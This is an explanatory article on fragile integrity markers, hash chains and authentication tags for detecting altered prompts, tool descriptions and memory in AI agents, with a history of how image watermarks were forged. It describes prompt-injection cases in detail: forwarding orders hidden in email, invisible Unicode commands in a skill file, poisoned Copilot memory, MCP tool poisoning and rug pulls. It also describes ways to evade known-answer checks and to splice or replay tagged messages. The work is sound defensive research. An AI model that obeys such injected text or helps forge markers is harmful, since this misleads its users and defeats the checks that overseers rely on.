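# Fragile integrity markers for detecting altered instructions in AI agent contexts

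## How an agent's instructions can be altered, and what a fragile marker checks

A fragile marker is a signal attached to text so that changing the text breaks the signal. Anyone who finds the marker broken has reason to think the text is no longer the version its author approved. Image watermarking uses fragile markers to help expose edited pictures, and researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading text and calling tools over many steps. Because its behaviour depends on what it reads, someone who can tamper with the text can often steer the agent. A marker might expose the tampering before the agent acts, provided the attacker cannot change the text without breaking the marker.

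For example, an assistant might read a user's email and send replies. Its developer has written standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might forbid it to send attachments outside the company. The user asks it to summarise the inbox and answer anything urgent. Software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. Here the context contains the system prompt, the request, a description of each tool, a file of notes from earlier sessions, and the emails. The model writes either an answer or a tool call. The software runs any tool call and adds the result to the context, which the model then reads again in full.

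All of this reaches the model as one body of text, and prompt injection exploits that. A prompt injection is text placed in data the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one message in it contains an order to forward all files to an outside address. The agent cannot reliably tell which of the two instructions came from its user. The wording of a request also doesn't settle whether it is an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that an email asking for "the IPO details" may be legitimate if a colleague sent it and an attack if somebody else did. LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, yielded 208,095 distinct attack samples.

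### Alteration and injection

An attacker can corrupt an agent's context by alteration or by injection, and a marker that detects one may not detect the other. Alteration changes text that the agent is supposed to trust, such as the system prompt, a tool description or the memory file. Injection leaves that text intact and adds new text, such as an email, that the agent may follow instead.

System prompts can be altered because they are often stored in ordinary databases and configuration files. On 28 February 2026, an automated hacking agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours it had read and write access to the production database, which contained the system prompts. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an attacker could have rewritten them with a single database command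 inside a single web request, without deploying new code or changing a file that someone might notice. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) counts 95 writable prompts and recommends version histories and integrity checks for them. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, did not change the prompts, so the incident shows only that they could have been altered.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, suffered a real one. Its statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, admits that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X in the early morning of 14 May 2025. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI's remedy was to publish the prompts, so that outsiders could review every change.

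Tool descriptions are easier to attack because outsiders write them. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool comes with a plain-language description that the agent's software copies word for word into the context. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios, most of them using the description, against 18 models in 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents). The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of trials, counting any trial in which the agent at least issued the attacker's tool call. None of the frameworks had an intentional defence. Almost all the resistance came from the models, whose attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

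The variant that matters most for fragile markers is the "rug pull". As *MCP-38* (2026) describes it, a tool server passes its first review with harmless descriptions and later replaces them, and current client software does not alert the user. For example, the email assistant's sending tool might gain a sentence asking for a blind copy of every message. A client that had kept a digest of the approved description would catch this change. It would not catch a description that was hostile when it was installed, because the digest would match the hostile text. A marker can show that a text is unchanged since somebody approved it, but not that the text was safe to approve.

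Human review is a poor substitute for such a check. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices from a repository curated by OpenAI and inserted a command in invisible Unicode characters. A user who installed the file in Claude and opened it to check it would have seen nothing wrong, but the model read the command and could act on it. Code that compares the file with the original byte by byte finds the difference.

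Alteration and injection are harder to tell apart in memory files. In another case collected by Chang and colleagues, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein carried an injection aimed at Microsoft's M365 Copilot. Copilot produced the requested summary, followed by a question about whether it had helped. The user's reply caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction reappeared in later conversations as part of the assistant's own notes. Because Copilot wrote the note through the normal channel, a system that marks whatever the agent saves would have marked the poisoned note as genuine.

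Some added text contains no instructions. Qu and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, which they call judgment manipulation, and give the example of a paper that includes praise for itself to sway an AI reviewer. Similarly, a sales email could be written to sound so urgent that the assistant puts it at the top of the summary. In such cases, the trusted text is intact and the model has followed only its user's instructions.

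Security practitioners make partly similar distinctions. OWASP, a software security organisation, lists hijacked goals, compromised tools and prompts, and poisoned memory as separate agent risks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

### Fragile, robust and semi-fragile markers

A robust marker, unlike a fragile one, is designed to survive changes, so that an owner can still recognise a text after someone has edited it. A semi-fragile marker should survive harmless changes and break under harmful ones. This would be useful for email, because mail programs rewrap lines and swap straight quotation marks for curly ones, which breaks a strictly fragile marker. But an attacker can try to exploit any change the marker tolerates. For example, a marker that ignores invisible characters would not have flagged the backdoored skill file.

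The verifier is the person or program that checks the marker. In most schemes the verifier needs a key, a secret value without which a valid marker should be hard to make. The simplest keyed marker is an authentication tag. Let *m* be the approved text, *k* the key and *F* a publicly known procedure that computes a short code from the two. The author attaches the tag *t* = *F*(*k*, *m*) to the text. The verifier receives some text *m′* and the tag *t*, computes *F*(*k*, *m′*), and accepts the text only if the result equals *t*.

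A plain hash does the same job without a key, so anyone can compute one. An intruder who could rewrite the prompts in Lilli's database could therefore also have rewritten any hashes stored beside them. A hash protects a text only if it is stored where the attacker cannot write. With a keyed tag, the key must be protected instead, because anyone who holds it can approve any text. A tag on Grok's prompt would have helped only if the person who changed the prompt had no access to the key.

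Verifiers make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts that the verifier wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of altered or hostile texts that it wrongly passes. For example, Shaikh and Montaruli's detector, which scanned for suspicious wording and used no marker, rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, a miss rate of about 56%. It also rejected nine of 125 harmless descriptions, a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. An authentication tag has far lower rates of both errors when used only to detect whether the bytes have changed, but it cannot show whether a new text is hostile.

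### Where a marker can sit

A marker can be attached to the text itself, where ordinary code checks it before the model reads anything. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, illustrates this with an email assistant. The user's request for a weekly report on all their emails goes into the context between labels that carry a short hash of the request's content, origin and metadata. The software can reject a request whose hash does not match. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends the method to the agent's history with a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the previous one, so removing or reordering an entry changes every later hash.

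Fragile markers are suited to detecting altered instructions. They do little against injected ones, because text from outside, such as a stranger's email, never had a marker to break. The software could refuse all unmarked text, but then the assistant could not read email. At most, the software can record which parts of the context came from outside. The check does not cover whether the model then obeys those parts.

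The marker can also be an answer that the model has to give. In known-answer detection, the software shows the model a suspect email and asks it to repeat a secret string. Failure is treated as a sign that the model followed something in the email instead. Planted test questions, or canaries, work on the same principle. These checks are aimed at injection because they measure the model's obedience. They can reveal an altered instruction only if the change happens to stop the model from giving the expected answer, and an extra line about blind copies probably would not.

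Chang and colleagues identify two gaps in the method. First, an injection may be conditional, such as an order to forward an invoice only if the user asks to pay it, and a test that does not meet the condition will not trigger it. Second, an agent that answers correctly may also have done something else.

When a language model writes the text, the marker can also be a statistical pattern in the wording. The model uses a secret key to choose among suitable words, and a verifier with the key measures how strongly the resulting pattern shows. In a fragile version, editing weakens the pattern enough for the verifier to detect the edit. The email assistant's own summaries and memory notes could carry such a marker. Incoming mail from people outside the system could not, and a system prompt typed by a human developer could do so only if a model first rephrased it. Short texts are also harder to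 check, because statistical evidence accumulates word by word, and many memory notes are only a sentence or two. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that watermarks hold up less well under attack in passages of less than 1,000 words.

### Four attackers

An attacker facing a robust watermark usually wants to destroy it, for instance to pass off machine-written text as human. Destroying a fragile marker mostly sets off the alarm, though an attacker might do this deliberately to stop the assistant from working. The dangerous attacker wants the marker to look intact and so has to forge, which means producing text that the verifier accepts although the key holder never approved it. One way to forge is splicing, which recombines pieces that each carry a valid marker, such as a genuine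 paragraph from last year's system prompt pasted into this year's.

How hard forging is depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Four levels are enough to sort most of the evidence:

- An unaware attacker writes a malicious email as though no check existed. Success against this attacker says little about any other.
- An adaptive attacker knows how the scheme works and lacks only the key. If the assistant has to return a secret string, this attacker words the email so as to leave that answer undisturbed.
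- A querying attacker can, in addition, submit texts and observe the outcome, for example by sending the assistant hundreds of variants and noting which ones get a reply.
- A learning attacker can also collect marked examples and train a model to imitate them. If the assistant marks its outgoing replies, everyone who corresponds with it receives free samples.

Wang and colleagues say that, ideally, even an adaptive attacker who knows every detail of the algorithm should be unable to forge a watermark without the key, but they acknowledge that researchers rarely tested watermarks this way. Their survey also covers querying attackers. One team needed about a million queries to forge an early watermark, while another argued that an attacker with access to a public detector can work out each word with very few. For learning attackers, one group had already trained a model to reproduce a watermark's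 word choices, though the method worked only on watermarks that directly adjust the model's word probabilities.

### An early proposal, and the names the work goes by

The same survey contains an early call for fragile watermarks in language models. In a short passage on future research, Wang and colleagues propose a scheme "similar to fragile watermarks in image watermarking", which tampering with data or models would destroy. The fragile watermark would detect changes immediately, while a robust watermark alongside it would serve long-term tracking and ownership. Elsewhere they ask for asymmetric cryptography, so that anyone could verify a watermark but only the key holder could create one. The proposal for fragile watermarks includes no construction or experiment. It was written with copyright and regulation in mind and does not discuss agents that read hostile mail.

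Later work has taken up parts of this programme but shares no common vocabulary, and a search for "fragile watermark" misses most of it. *A2AS* uses the term authenticated prompts, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* uses authenticated context. Some related papers use the word integrity more broadly. For Qu and colleagues, it means that everything an agent does should follow from its user's intent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, allows any content in the context and checks authority when a tool is called. Research on known-answer checks and canaries is mostly described as prompt injection detection.

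Two years after the survey, *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to what the survey had asked for. Its method embeds a robust and a fragile signal together in generated text, under independent keys, and its detector labels text as "intact", "tampered" or "no watermark". An email assistant with this detector might be able to tell that someone had edited its own notes, but the detector should return "no watermark" for a message from a stranger, whether honest or hostile.

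## What image watermarking theory promises, and how its markers were forged

In the 1990s, engineers designed fragile watermarks so that newspapers, courts and hospitals could tell whether somebody had edited a digital photograph. Digital signatures could already do this for any file. They are codes that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. But a signature is stored alongside the image and can get lost, and a failed check doesn't show which part changed. A watermark is in the pixels themselves, and its designers wanted it to show where the edit was. They therefore marked each small part of an image separately, and the best-known forgeries exploit this.

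### Yeung and Mintzer's table

Yeung and Mintzer of IBM published an early scheme in 1997. The owner chooses a secret key and a black-and-white logo as large as the image. A random number generator, started from the key, fills a look-up table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible pixel value. To mark the image, software changes each pixel whose bit in the table differs from the logo's bit at that position. If the logo has a 1 and the pixel's value, 117, has a 0 in the table, the software changes the pixel to a nearby value with a 1, perhaps 118. The verifier later looks up every pixel in the table and compares the resulting picture with the logo.

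An editor who does not know about the mark has roughly an even chance of getting the right bit at each altered pixel, so an edit to 20 pixels goes unnoticed about once in a million attempts. The scheme does not detect cropping, because each pixel is checked separately and the remaining pixels still yield their part of the logo.

### Wong's blocks

Ping Wah Wong of Hewlett-Packard replaced the table with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short digest and gives an unpredictably different digest if the input changes at all. The patent application, first filed in April 1998, sets out the whole method. Wong (1999), in *A method and apparatus for digital watermarking of images*, works with greyscale images, in which each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. The lowest bit of that number decides only whether it is odd or even, and changing it has no visible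 effect. Software cuts the image into blocks, typically of 8 × 8 pixels, and treats each block as follows:

1. Set the lowest bit of every pixel to 0. Call the result *X*.
2. Compute the digest *d* = *H*(*K*, *M*, *N*, *X*), where *K* is the secret key and *M* and *N* are the width and height of the whole image. Keep as many bits of *d* as the block has pixels.
3. Combine *d* with *B*, the piece of the logo that belongs to this block, by exclusive-or: *C* = *d* ⊕ *B*. The result has a 1 wherever the two bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
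4. Write *C* into the lowest bits that step 1 cleared.

The verifier reads *C* from the lowest bits, clears them, recomputes *d* and calculates *C* ⊕ *d*. XORing with *d* twice cancels it out, so the result for an untouched block is *B*, its piece of the logo.

A block of four pixels is enough to show the steps. The digest here is an invented one.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
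| Original value | 143 | 90 | 200 | 65 |
| Lowest bit cleared (*X*) | 142 | 90 | 200 | 64 |
| Digest *d* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logo piece *B* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *C* = *d* ⊕ *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marked value | 143 | 90 | 201 | 64 |

Verifying the marked block gives 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100, which is the logo piece. If someone darkens the second pixel from 90 to 30, the input to the hash changes. The digest might become 1011, and the verifier would then get 1010 ⊕ 1011 = 0001, which does not match the logo piece. If someone instead changes only a lowest bit, turning 201 into 200, the digest stays the same and the verifier gets 1110, which differs from the logo piece only at the edited pixel.

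In a demonstration in the patent, someone pastes a drinking glass into a marked picture, and the extracted logo is intact except for a patch of noise where the glass is. Cropping the picture turns the entire logo into noise, because the width and height are inputs to every digest. Wong also considers treating the whole image as one block but advises against it, because a failed check would not show where the image was changed.

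A second version uses public-key cryptography. The hash takes no secret input, and the owner encrypts *C* with a private key before writing it into the pixels, so anyone can verify the mark but only the owner can make one. But Lin and Delp (2001) found in *A Review of Fragile Image Watermarks* that in the vast majority of published fragile schemes, anyone who could check an image could also mark one.

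### The arithmetic of guessing

If the check has *m* bits and the attacker edits a block blindly, the new digest is effectively random, so the edit passes with probability 2^−*m*. That is one chance in 16 in the four-pixel example, and about one in 18 quintillion for an 8 × 8 block, where *m* is 64.

The attacker needs far fewer items if any two with matching digests will do. Among *n* items there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−*m*, so the expected number of matches is about *n*²/2^(*m*+1). A match becomes likely once *n* reaches roughly 2^(*m*/2). This is the birthday problem, in which a group of just 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. With 64-bit digests, the attacker needs about 2^32 items, or 4.3 billion. Their digests would take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

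The check must be 128 bits long for such a search to take 2^64 steps. A scheme that hides one bit in each pixel then needs blocks with twice as many pixels, so it locates edits less precisely.

Wong argues in the patent that to alter a block unnoticed, an attacker would have to find a different block with the same digest, which the properties of hash functions make infeasible. This argument covers an attacker who replaces a block's pixels and keeps its old check value, but not one who moves a genuine block together with its genuine check value.

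### Recovering the table

Yeung and Mintzer's scheme had a more basic weakness, because an attacker could recover its secret table. Memon, Shende and Wong examined the scheme in 1999 and found, as Lin and Delp report, that an attacker who knows the logo has drastically fewer tables to search. Each marked pixel then reveals one entry: if a pixel of value 118 sits where the logo has a 1, the table must assign 1 to 118. A greyscale table has only 256 entries, so one photograph may reveal most of them. Memon, Shende and Wong suggested tables that vary with position, so that the attacker has far more entries to recover.

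Fridrich, Goljan and Memon then showed in *Further Attacks on Yeung-Mintzer Fragile Watermarking Scheme* (2000) that an attacker can forge the marker without knowing the logo, given two or more images marked with the same key and logo. Pixels at the same position in two such images must have the same bit in the table, so if one image has 118 there and the other has 45, those two values share a bit. Two images of 512 × 512 pixels supply 262,144 such pairs, usually more than enough to sort the 256 possible values into two groups. The attacker can then replace any value with another from its group without changing the extracted logo.

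One image is enough if the attacker can also consult a verifier. In *Efficient Oracle Attacks on Yeung-Mintzer and Variant Authentication Schemes*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues change a single pixel, submit the image and note whether the verifier accepts it. If it does, the table assigns the old and new values the same bit. For a greyscale table, 255 such queries would compare one value with all the others. The attack works even if the verifier doesn't reveal where the tampering is, and it extends to variants of the scheme. A blind 20-pixel edit passes the check only about once in a million times, but the check no longer stops an attacker who has a few hundred responses from the verifier.

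### Recombining valid blocks

Wong's hash does not leak its key in this way, but an attack defeated the scheme without breaking the hash. Holliman and Memon (2000), in *Counterfeiting attacks on oblivious block-wise independent invisible watermarking schemes*, showed that an attacker without the secret key can forge one image's watermark into another if the scheme marks each block independently.

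In Wong's secret-key scheme, a block's validity depends on the key, the image's width and height, the block's pixels and its piece of the logo. It does not depend on the block's position or on which image the block came from. A valid block therefore remains valid at any position with the same logo piece, in any image of the same size marked with the same key. To forge a picture, an attacker collects marked images and groups their blocks by logo piece. The attacker then replaces each block of the picture with the most similar block from the group for that position's logo piece, including its lowest bits. Verification then recovers the correct logo piece from every block. This is called the vector quantisation attack, after a compression method that replaces each block of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed collection.

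A forgery looks better when the forger has more blocks to choose from. Wong suggests filling the image with repeated copies of a small logo. If a 64 × 64 logo is tiled across a 512 × 512 image, the logo has 64 distinct pieces and each occurs 64 times. A hundred marked images then provide 6,400 candidate blocks for every position. If the logo does not repeat, they may provide only 100, and a complete portrait made from these would probably look coarse. A smaller forgery, such as hiding a car's number plate, needs only a few grey blocks of road or bodywork with the right logo pieces, and a single image may contain them.

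A blind edit to one block passes with probability 2^−64, but a block copied to a suitable position always passes, and would still pass with a 256-bit digest.

*Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) describes another attack from the same year, which copies a mark from one image to another. The attacker estimates the watermark in the first image by filtering, adapts the estimate to the second image and inserts it there. This requires neither the key nor any knowledge of the algorithm, and it was very effective in the paper's experiments on commercial and non-commercial schemes. The paper mainly concerns copyright marks. Wong's mark would not survive the transfer, because each check value depends on the pixels above it. The attack threatens markers that stay the same whatever they are attached to, such as a secret phrase that opens every genuine message, because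 anyone who sees the phrase once can put it on a message of their own.

Barreto, Kim and Rijmen, in *Toward Secure Public-Key Blockwise Fragile Authentication Watermarking* (2002), pointed out that cut-and-paste also defeats Wong's public-key version, and added a birthday attack. The hash in that version has no secret input, so attackers can compute digests themselves. For the birthday attack, an attacker must also persuade the owner to mark an image of the attacker's choosing. The attacker makes 2^32 variants each of a harmless block and a harmful one, for example by adjusting the second-lowest bit in 32 of the 64 pixels. Those variants form 2^64 harmless-harmful pairs, so about one pair should have matching 64-bit digests. The owner marks the harmless block from that pair, and the attacker moves the resulting check value to the harmful one.

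An attacker without that influence can collect blocks that the owner has already marked. A 512 × 512 image contains 4,096 of them, or 2^12, so the attacker would have to try about 2^52 harmful versions to match any one of them. With a million such images, the attacker would need only about 2^32. Marking more images with one key therefore makes forgery easier, as it does in Holliman and Memon's attack.

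### Why the first chain failed

Wong's blocks were vulnerable because nothing tied them together, so designers began to include neighbouring blocks in each block's hash. Barreto, Kim and Rijmen built an efficient version called hash block chaining version 1 (HBC1). Each hash covers the block's own pixels, the previous block's pixels and the block's index in the image. A block fails verification if it is copied to another position or if its predecessor is different.

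The same three researchers then broke it with what they called a transplantation attack. Suppose that two marked images of the same size contain these blocks at the same positions:

- first image: A, D, B, C
- second image: A, E, B, C

The blocks A, B and C are identical in both images apart from their lowest bits. The attacker takes E and the B that follows it from the second image, with their check values, and puts them in the first image in place of D and B. No check fails. The check on E covers A and E, and the check on B covers E and B, all of which are present. The check on C also passes, because the two copies of B differ only in their lowest bits, which C's hash does not include.

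Two photographs seldom have identical blocks at the same positions, but two scanned forms often do because much of a form is blank. Two cheques, for example, might differ only in the amount. Including more neighbours in the hash helps only a little, because the attacker then needs a wider identical margin, which is not hard to find on a mostly white page.

In the second version, HBC2, each hash also covers the signature on the previous block, and the owner uses randomised signatures, so signing the same content twice gives two different results. In the example, the signatures on A differ between the two images even though the pixels match. The check on E covers A's signature from the second image, so it fails in the first. The check on C also fails, because it covers the signature that used to be on B. The randomness also hinders the birthday attack, because each digest depends on a signature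 that does not exist yet and an attacker can no longer compute digests in advance.

Fridrich (2002), in *Security of fragile authentication watermarks with localization*, changed the logo in Wong's scheme instead. The logo piece in each block has a symmetrical structure and contains the block's index, an image number or time stamp, and an identifier for the author. If someone has altered the pixels, the extracted piece looks like noise and is no longer symmetrical. If the block is genuine but belongs elsewhere, the piece is still symmetrical, but the information in it doesn't match the block's current location. The verifier can therefore distinguish an edited block from a moved one and tell where the moved one came from.

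The symmetrical logo weakens the check against blind edits. For example, a 64-bit logo piece could hold 32 bits of information and their mirror image. A blind edit would then produce a symmetrical pattern with probability 2^−32 instead of 2^−64, although the pattern would almost certainly carry a wrong address. According to Fridrich's abstract, the scheme resists all attacks known at the time, including Holliman and Memon's. That protection requires the owner to give every image a different number, and the verifier to read the address and know what it should be.

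### Locating a change and resisting splicing

The surest defence against splicing is to hash the entire image at once. However, the check then fails in the same way whether one pixel has changed or the whole picture has been replaced. Wolfgang and Delp (2001) note in *Fragile Watermarking Using the VW2D Watermark* that someone with the original could still locate the change by comparing the two images, but a verifier often has no original.

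They also tried a compromise for hashes stored outside the image, with one digest for each row and one for each column. Altering one pixel changes one row digest and one column digest, which locates the pixel where that row and column cross. If two regions that share no rows or columns change, the affected rows and columns cross in four places, so the verifier wrongly suspects two intact regions. Storing one digest per block avoids this error but takes more space. For a 512 × 512 greyscale image with 8 × 8 blocks, 16-byte digests take up 65,536 bytes, a quarter of the size of the image.

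The main designs compare as follows.

| What each check covers | What an edit to one block flags | Forgery that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | The whole image | An entire old image |
| One block (Wong) | That block | Any valid block with the right logo piece |
| A block and the pixels of the one before (HBC1) | Two blocks | Pieces with identical surroundings |
| A block with its image number and index (Fridrich) | That block | An entire old image, unless the verifier knows which number to expect |

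Çelik, Sharma and colleagues (2002), in *Hierarchical watermarking for secure image authentication with localization*, start from the same dilemma: several published schemes were either open to the vector quantisation attack or gave up some accuracy in locating edits. They sign the image at several scales. Each small block has a signature, as does each larger block made of small ones, and a final signature covers the whole image. According to Çelik and colleagues, the top signature completely defeats the vector quantisation attack, while the lowest level still locates ordinary edits. A collage of valid small blocks would pass at the lowest level but fail further up, which would show that the image is a forgery, though not necessarily which pieces are foreign.

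Signature length is also a problem, because an 8 × 8 block has only 64 lowest bits and strong signatures are longer. Ouda and El-Sakka (2005) found that most block-based methods sacrificed accuracy to resist counterfeiting. To avoid this, they generated overlapping watermark segments, so that a long signature could protect a small block.

Making a marker tolerate harmless changes can also make it miss tampering. Slight compression alters nearly every block of an image, so a strict hash flags practically the whole picture. Wolfgang and Delp compared a block hash with their own semi-fragile scheme, VW2D, in which the user sets a threshold for how much change to accept. They blurred a region of 256 blocks in a photograph of a tiger. The block hash flagged the entire region. VW2D flagged 255 blocks with the threshold at zero, 42 at 100 and three at 200. With a stronger blur, the figures were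 256, 101 and 42. Even the modest threshold of 100 therefore missed more than four-fifths of the lightly blurred blocks. The test used a fixed filter and no attacker, and someone choosing edits to stay under the threshold could presumably get more changes past it.

Sound repairs have existed since 2002, but designers have kept proposing schemes without them. *Cryptanalysis of a Hamming Code and Logistic-Map based Pixel-Level Active Forgery Detection* (Benrhouma, 2022) broke a recent fragile watermark that relied on chaotic functions. These are formulas whose output changes greatly with a small change in the starting value and looks random, but looking random does not guarantee that a watermark can't be forged.

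### From blocks to messages

An agent's context can be treated like an image, with messages as the blocks and the conversation as the picture. Suppose the email assistant's software gives each message its own authentication tag, which covers only that message's text. An attacker who can write to the stored conversation but doesn't have the key cannot change a word without breaking a tag, though they can still splice together messages that already have valid tags.

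An attacker can copy, delete or reorder tagged messages while all the tags remain valid, however long they are. Suppose that in March the user replied "Yes, send it" to a draft about lunch. The attacker can copy that reply, with its tag, to a point in the June conversation where the assistant asked whether to send the company accounts to an outside address. The attacker might instead delete the developer's later instruction to stop forwarding invoices to a former accountant, which leaves the earlier instruction to forward them in force. If the user wrote "use the first draft" and then "use the second draft", swapping the two messages reverses the decision.

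The image repairs have fairly direct equivalents in agent contexts. Fridrich's block index becomes a message number, and the image number becomes a conversation identifier. A hash chain over the sequence of prompts and replies replaces neighbour dependence. Software that includes this information in every tag will catch the copied reply and the swapped instructions.

Deletion at the end of a conversation is harder to catch. Wong could include an image's width and height in every hash because its size is final when the owner marks it. A conversation keeps growing, and if an attacker removes the last three messages, the rest is a valid shorter conversation. The verifier needs a separate, protected record of how many messages there should be.

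An attacker can also replay a whole document, such as last year's system prompt with all its tags in order. Wolfgang and Delp describe a time-stamping service that numbers each request and includes a hash of earlier entries in the next certificate, which makes backdating difficult. Such a service could prove that the prompt existed last year, but the verifier would still have to know that the developer has since replaced it.

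Locating an alteration is also less useful in an agent's context than in a photograph. If one corner of a news picture fails the check, an editor can often rely on the rest. But if software removes only the failed message and carries on, an attacker could delete the instruction about the former accountant by corrupting one letter of it. It is probably safer to reject the whole context or reload it from an approved copy. A designer who accepts that can use a single check over the whole context and avoid most splicing problems.

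### Where the comparison breaks down

The transplantation attack needs identical material on both sides of the stolen piece. Such repetition is unusual in photographs but common in conversations, where "Yes", "OK" and "Please continue" occur in almost every exchange with an assistant. A chain that covers only the wording of neighbouring messages would therefore be weaker for text than for pictures. The vector quantisation attack may be harder to carry out on text, because it benefits from the eye's tolerance for approximate matches. A forger of text has to find genuine messages that already have the desired meaning, and there may be few of them.

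Text typed by a person also has no equivalent of a pixel's lowest bit, where a check value can be hidden without anyone noticing. Agent software seldom needs such a hiding place, because it controls how it stores messages and can put a tag beside each one. Hidden markers, such as the paired watermarks of Feng and colleagues, matter more when messages leave that software as plain text.

The largest difference is that the verifier of an agent's context needs to know whose words count as instructions, as well as whether anything has changed. A photograph is complete when its owner marks it, so anything added later is tampering, and the verifier only needs to check whether the pixels have changed. An agent's context is supposed to keep receiving new material, so an addition alone does not show tampering.

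Fridrich's author identifier comes closest to what an agent needs, because it shows who marked a block as well as whether the block is intact. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the block is an instruction. The finance director's key might sign both a request to the assistant and a newsletter that the assistant only has to summarise, and only the request should count as an instruction.

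## Formal guarantees for context checked by ordinary code

When agent software keeps a marker beside each message, ordinary code can check the marker byte by byte. Cryptographers can prove properties of this check because it doesn't use a language model.

The basic marker is the authentication tag, a short code that a procedure *F* computes from a key and a message. Several agent designs use HMAC, a standard way of building *F* from a hash function. Cryptographers call a tag unforgeable if an attacker who can get valid tags from the key holder on any messages they choose will still almost always fail to produce a valid tag on a different message.

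Tagging each message separately would still allow splicing, as tagging image blocks separately did. A hash chain prevents this by making each tag depend on its message and everything before it.

### Building and attacking a chain

Give the conversation an identifier *c*. Let *m*ₙ be the message at position *n*, and *s*ₙ its source, such as the developer, the user or the mail server. The chain starts with *d*₀ = *H*(*c*), and each new message gets the digest

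*d*ₙ = *H*(*d*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *n*).

Anyone can compute *H*, so an attacker who can write to the stored conversation could change it and then rebuild the whole chain. The software therefore adds one keyed tag over the latest digest, *T*ₙ = *F*(*k*, *c*, *n*, *d*ₙ), and recomputes it whenever the conversation grows. It also keeps *n* in a counter that the attacker cannot write to.

The software has to mark where each field ends. If it joined the fields without marking them, the message "Pay 10" from source 07 and the message "Pay 100" from source 7 would both become "Pay 1007" and get the same digest. The software can avoid this by writing the length of each field in front of it.

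To prove that the chain works, suppose the verifier accepts an altered conversation of *n* messages. Either the attacker forged the tag, or the key holder once tagged exactly that identifier, length and final digest. In the second case, if the key holder tags only one version of the conversation at each length, the altered chain ends in the same digest as the true one. Equal digests mean either equal inputs or a collision, and finding a collision in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts. Without a collision, the last message, its source, its position and the previous digest all match. The same argument applies to the previous digest, and so on back to the start, so the two conversations are identical.

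Suppose the email assistant's stored conversation looks like this:

| Position | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Never send attachments outside the company. |
| 2 | User | Summarise today's mail. |
| 3 | Mail server | An email from a supplier |
| 4 | User | Stop forwarding invoices to our former accountant. |
| 5 | User | Now answer anything urgent. |

An attacker with write access but no key can try several changes. The last column assumes that the attacker also recomputes the digests.

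| Change | First check to fail | Check that fails after recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "Never" from message 1 | *d*₁ | The tag on *d*₅ |
| Delete message 4 | The digest of message 5, which covers *d*₄ | The tag, because the attacker has none for the new chain |
| Copy "Yes, send it" from March to position 6 | The copied digest, which covers the messages before it in March | The tag, for the same reason |
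| Substitute the whole March conversation and its tag | The identifier *c* | The tag, which covers March's identifier |
| Cut messages 4 and 5 and restore the old tag *T*₃ | The counter, which stands at 5 | The counter |

In the last case every digest and the tag are genuine, so only the counter reveals the cut.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a keyed chain on logs of ten entries. The attacks changed a field, deleted the middle entry, swapped the first two entries, replaced a tag with random characters, or forged one entry and updated the next entry to match. The verifier caught all 500 attempts. The attacker never had the key, so the result mainly confirms that the code behaves as the mathematics predicts. None of the attacks removed entries from the end.

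Some designs leave out part of this protection. *SMSR* (2026) describes a tag for each entry in an agent's memory, computed from the entry's content, the session and the time. The tag reveals an edited entry but not a deleted one, because it includes no count and no link to other entries. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) calls its audit log hash-chained, but describes each line as carrying an unkeyed hash of only that line. Someone with write access could delete a line, or rewrite one and recompute its hash, and the remaining lines would still pass the check.

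### Authenticated prompts and shrinking permissions

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Mohan Rajagopalan and Vinay Rao, February 2026) builds a chain into a larger system. The system runs on the MACAW platform, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this field.

The chain is what they call authenticated context. Each context belongs to one named user or agent, and the software rejects updates from anyone else. After every tool call or model response, it computes

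*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ *result*),

where *σ* is the agent's signature on the request that led to the result and ‖ means joining. The request includes a sequence number, and the software refuses a request with an old number. The tool also signs its result, so an attacker who rewrites a result needs the tool's key as well as new hashes. A context can hold attestations too, which are signed records that a step took place. A policy might, for example, forbid the agent to use customer data until the context contains an attestation that another tool has anonymised it.

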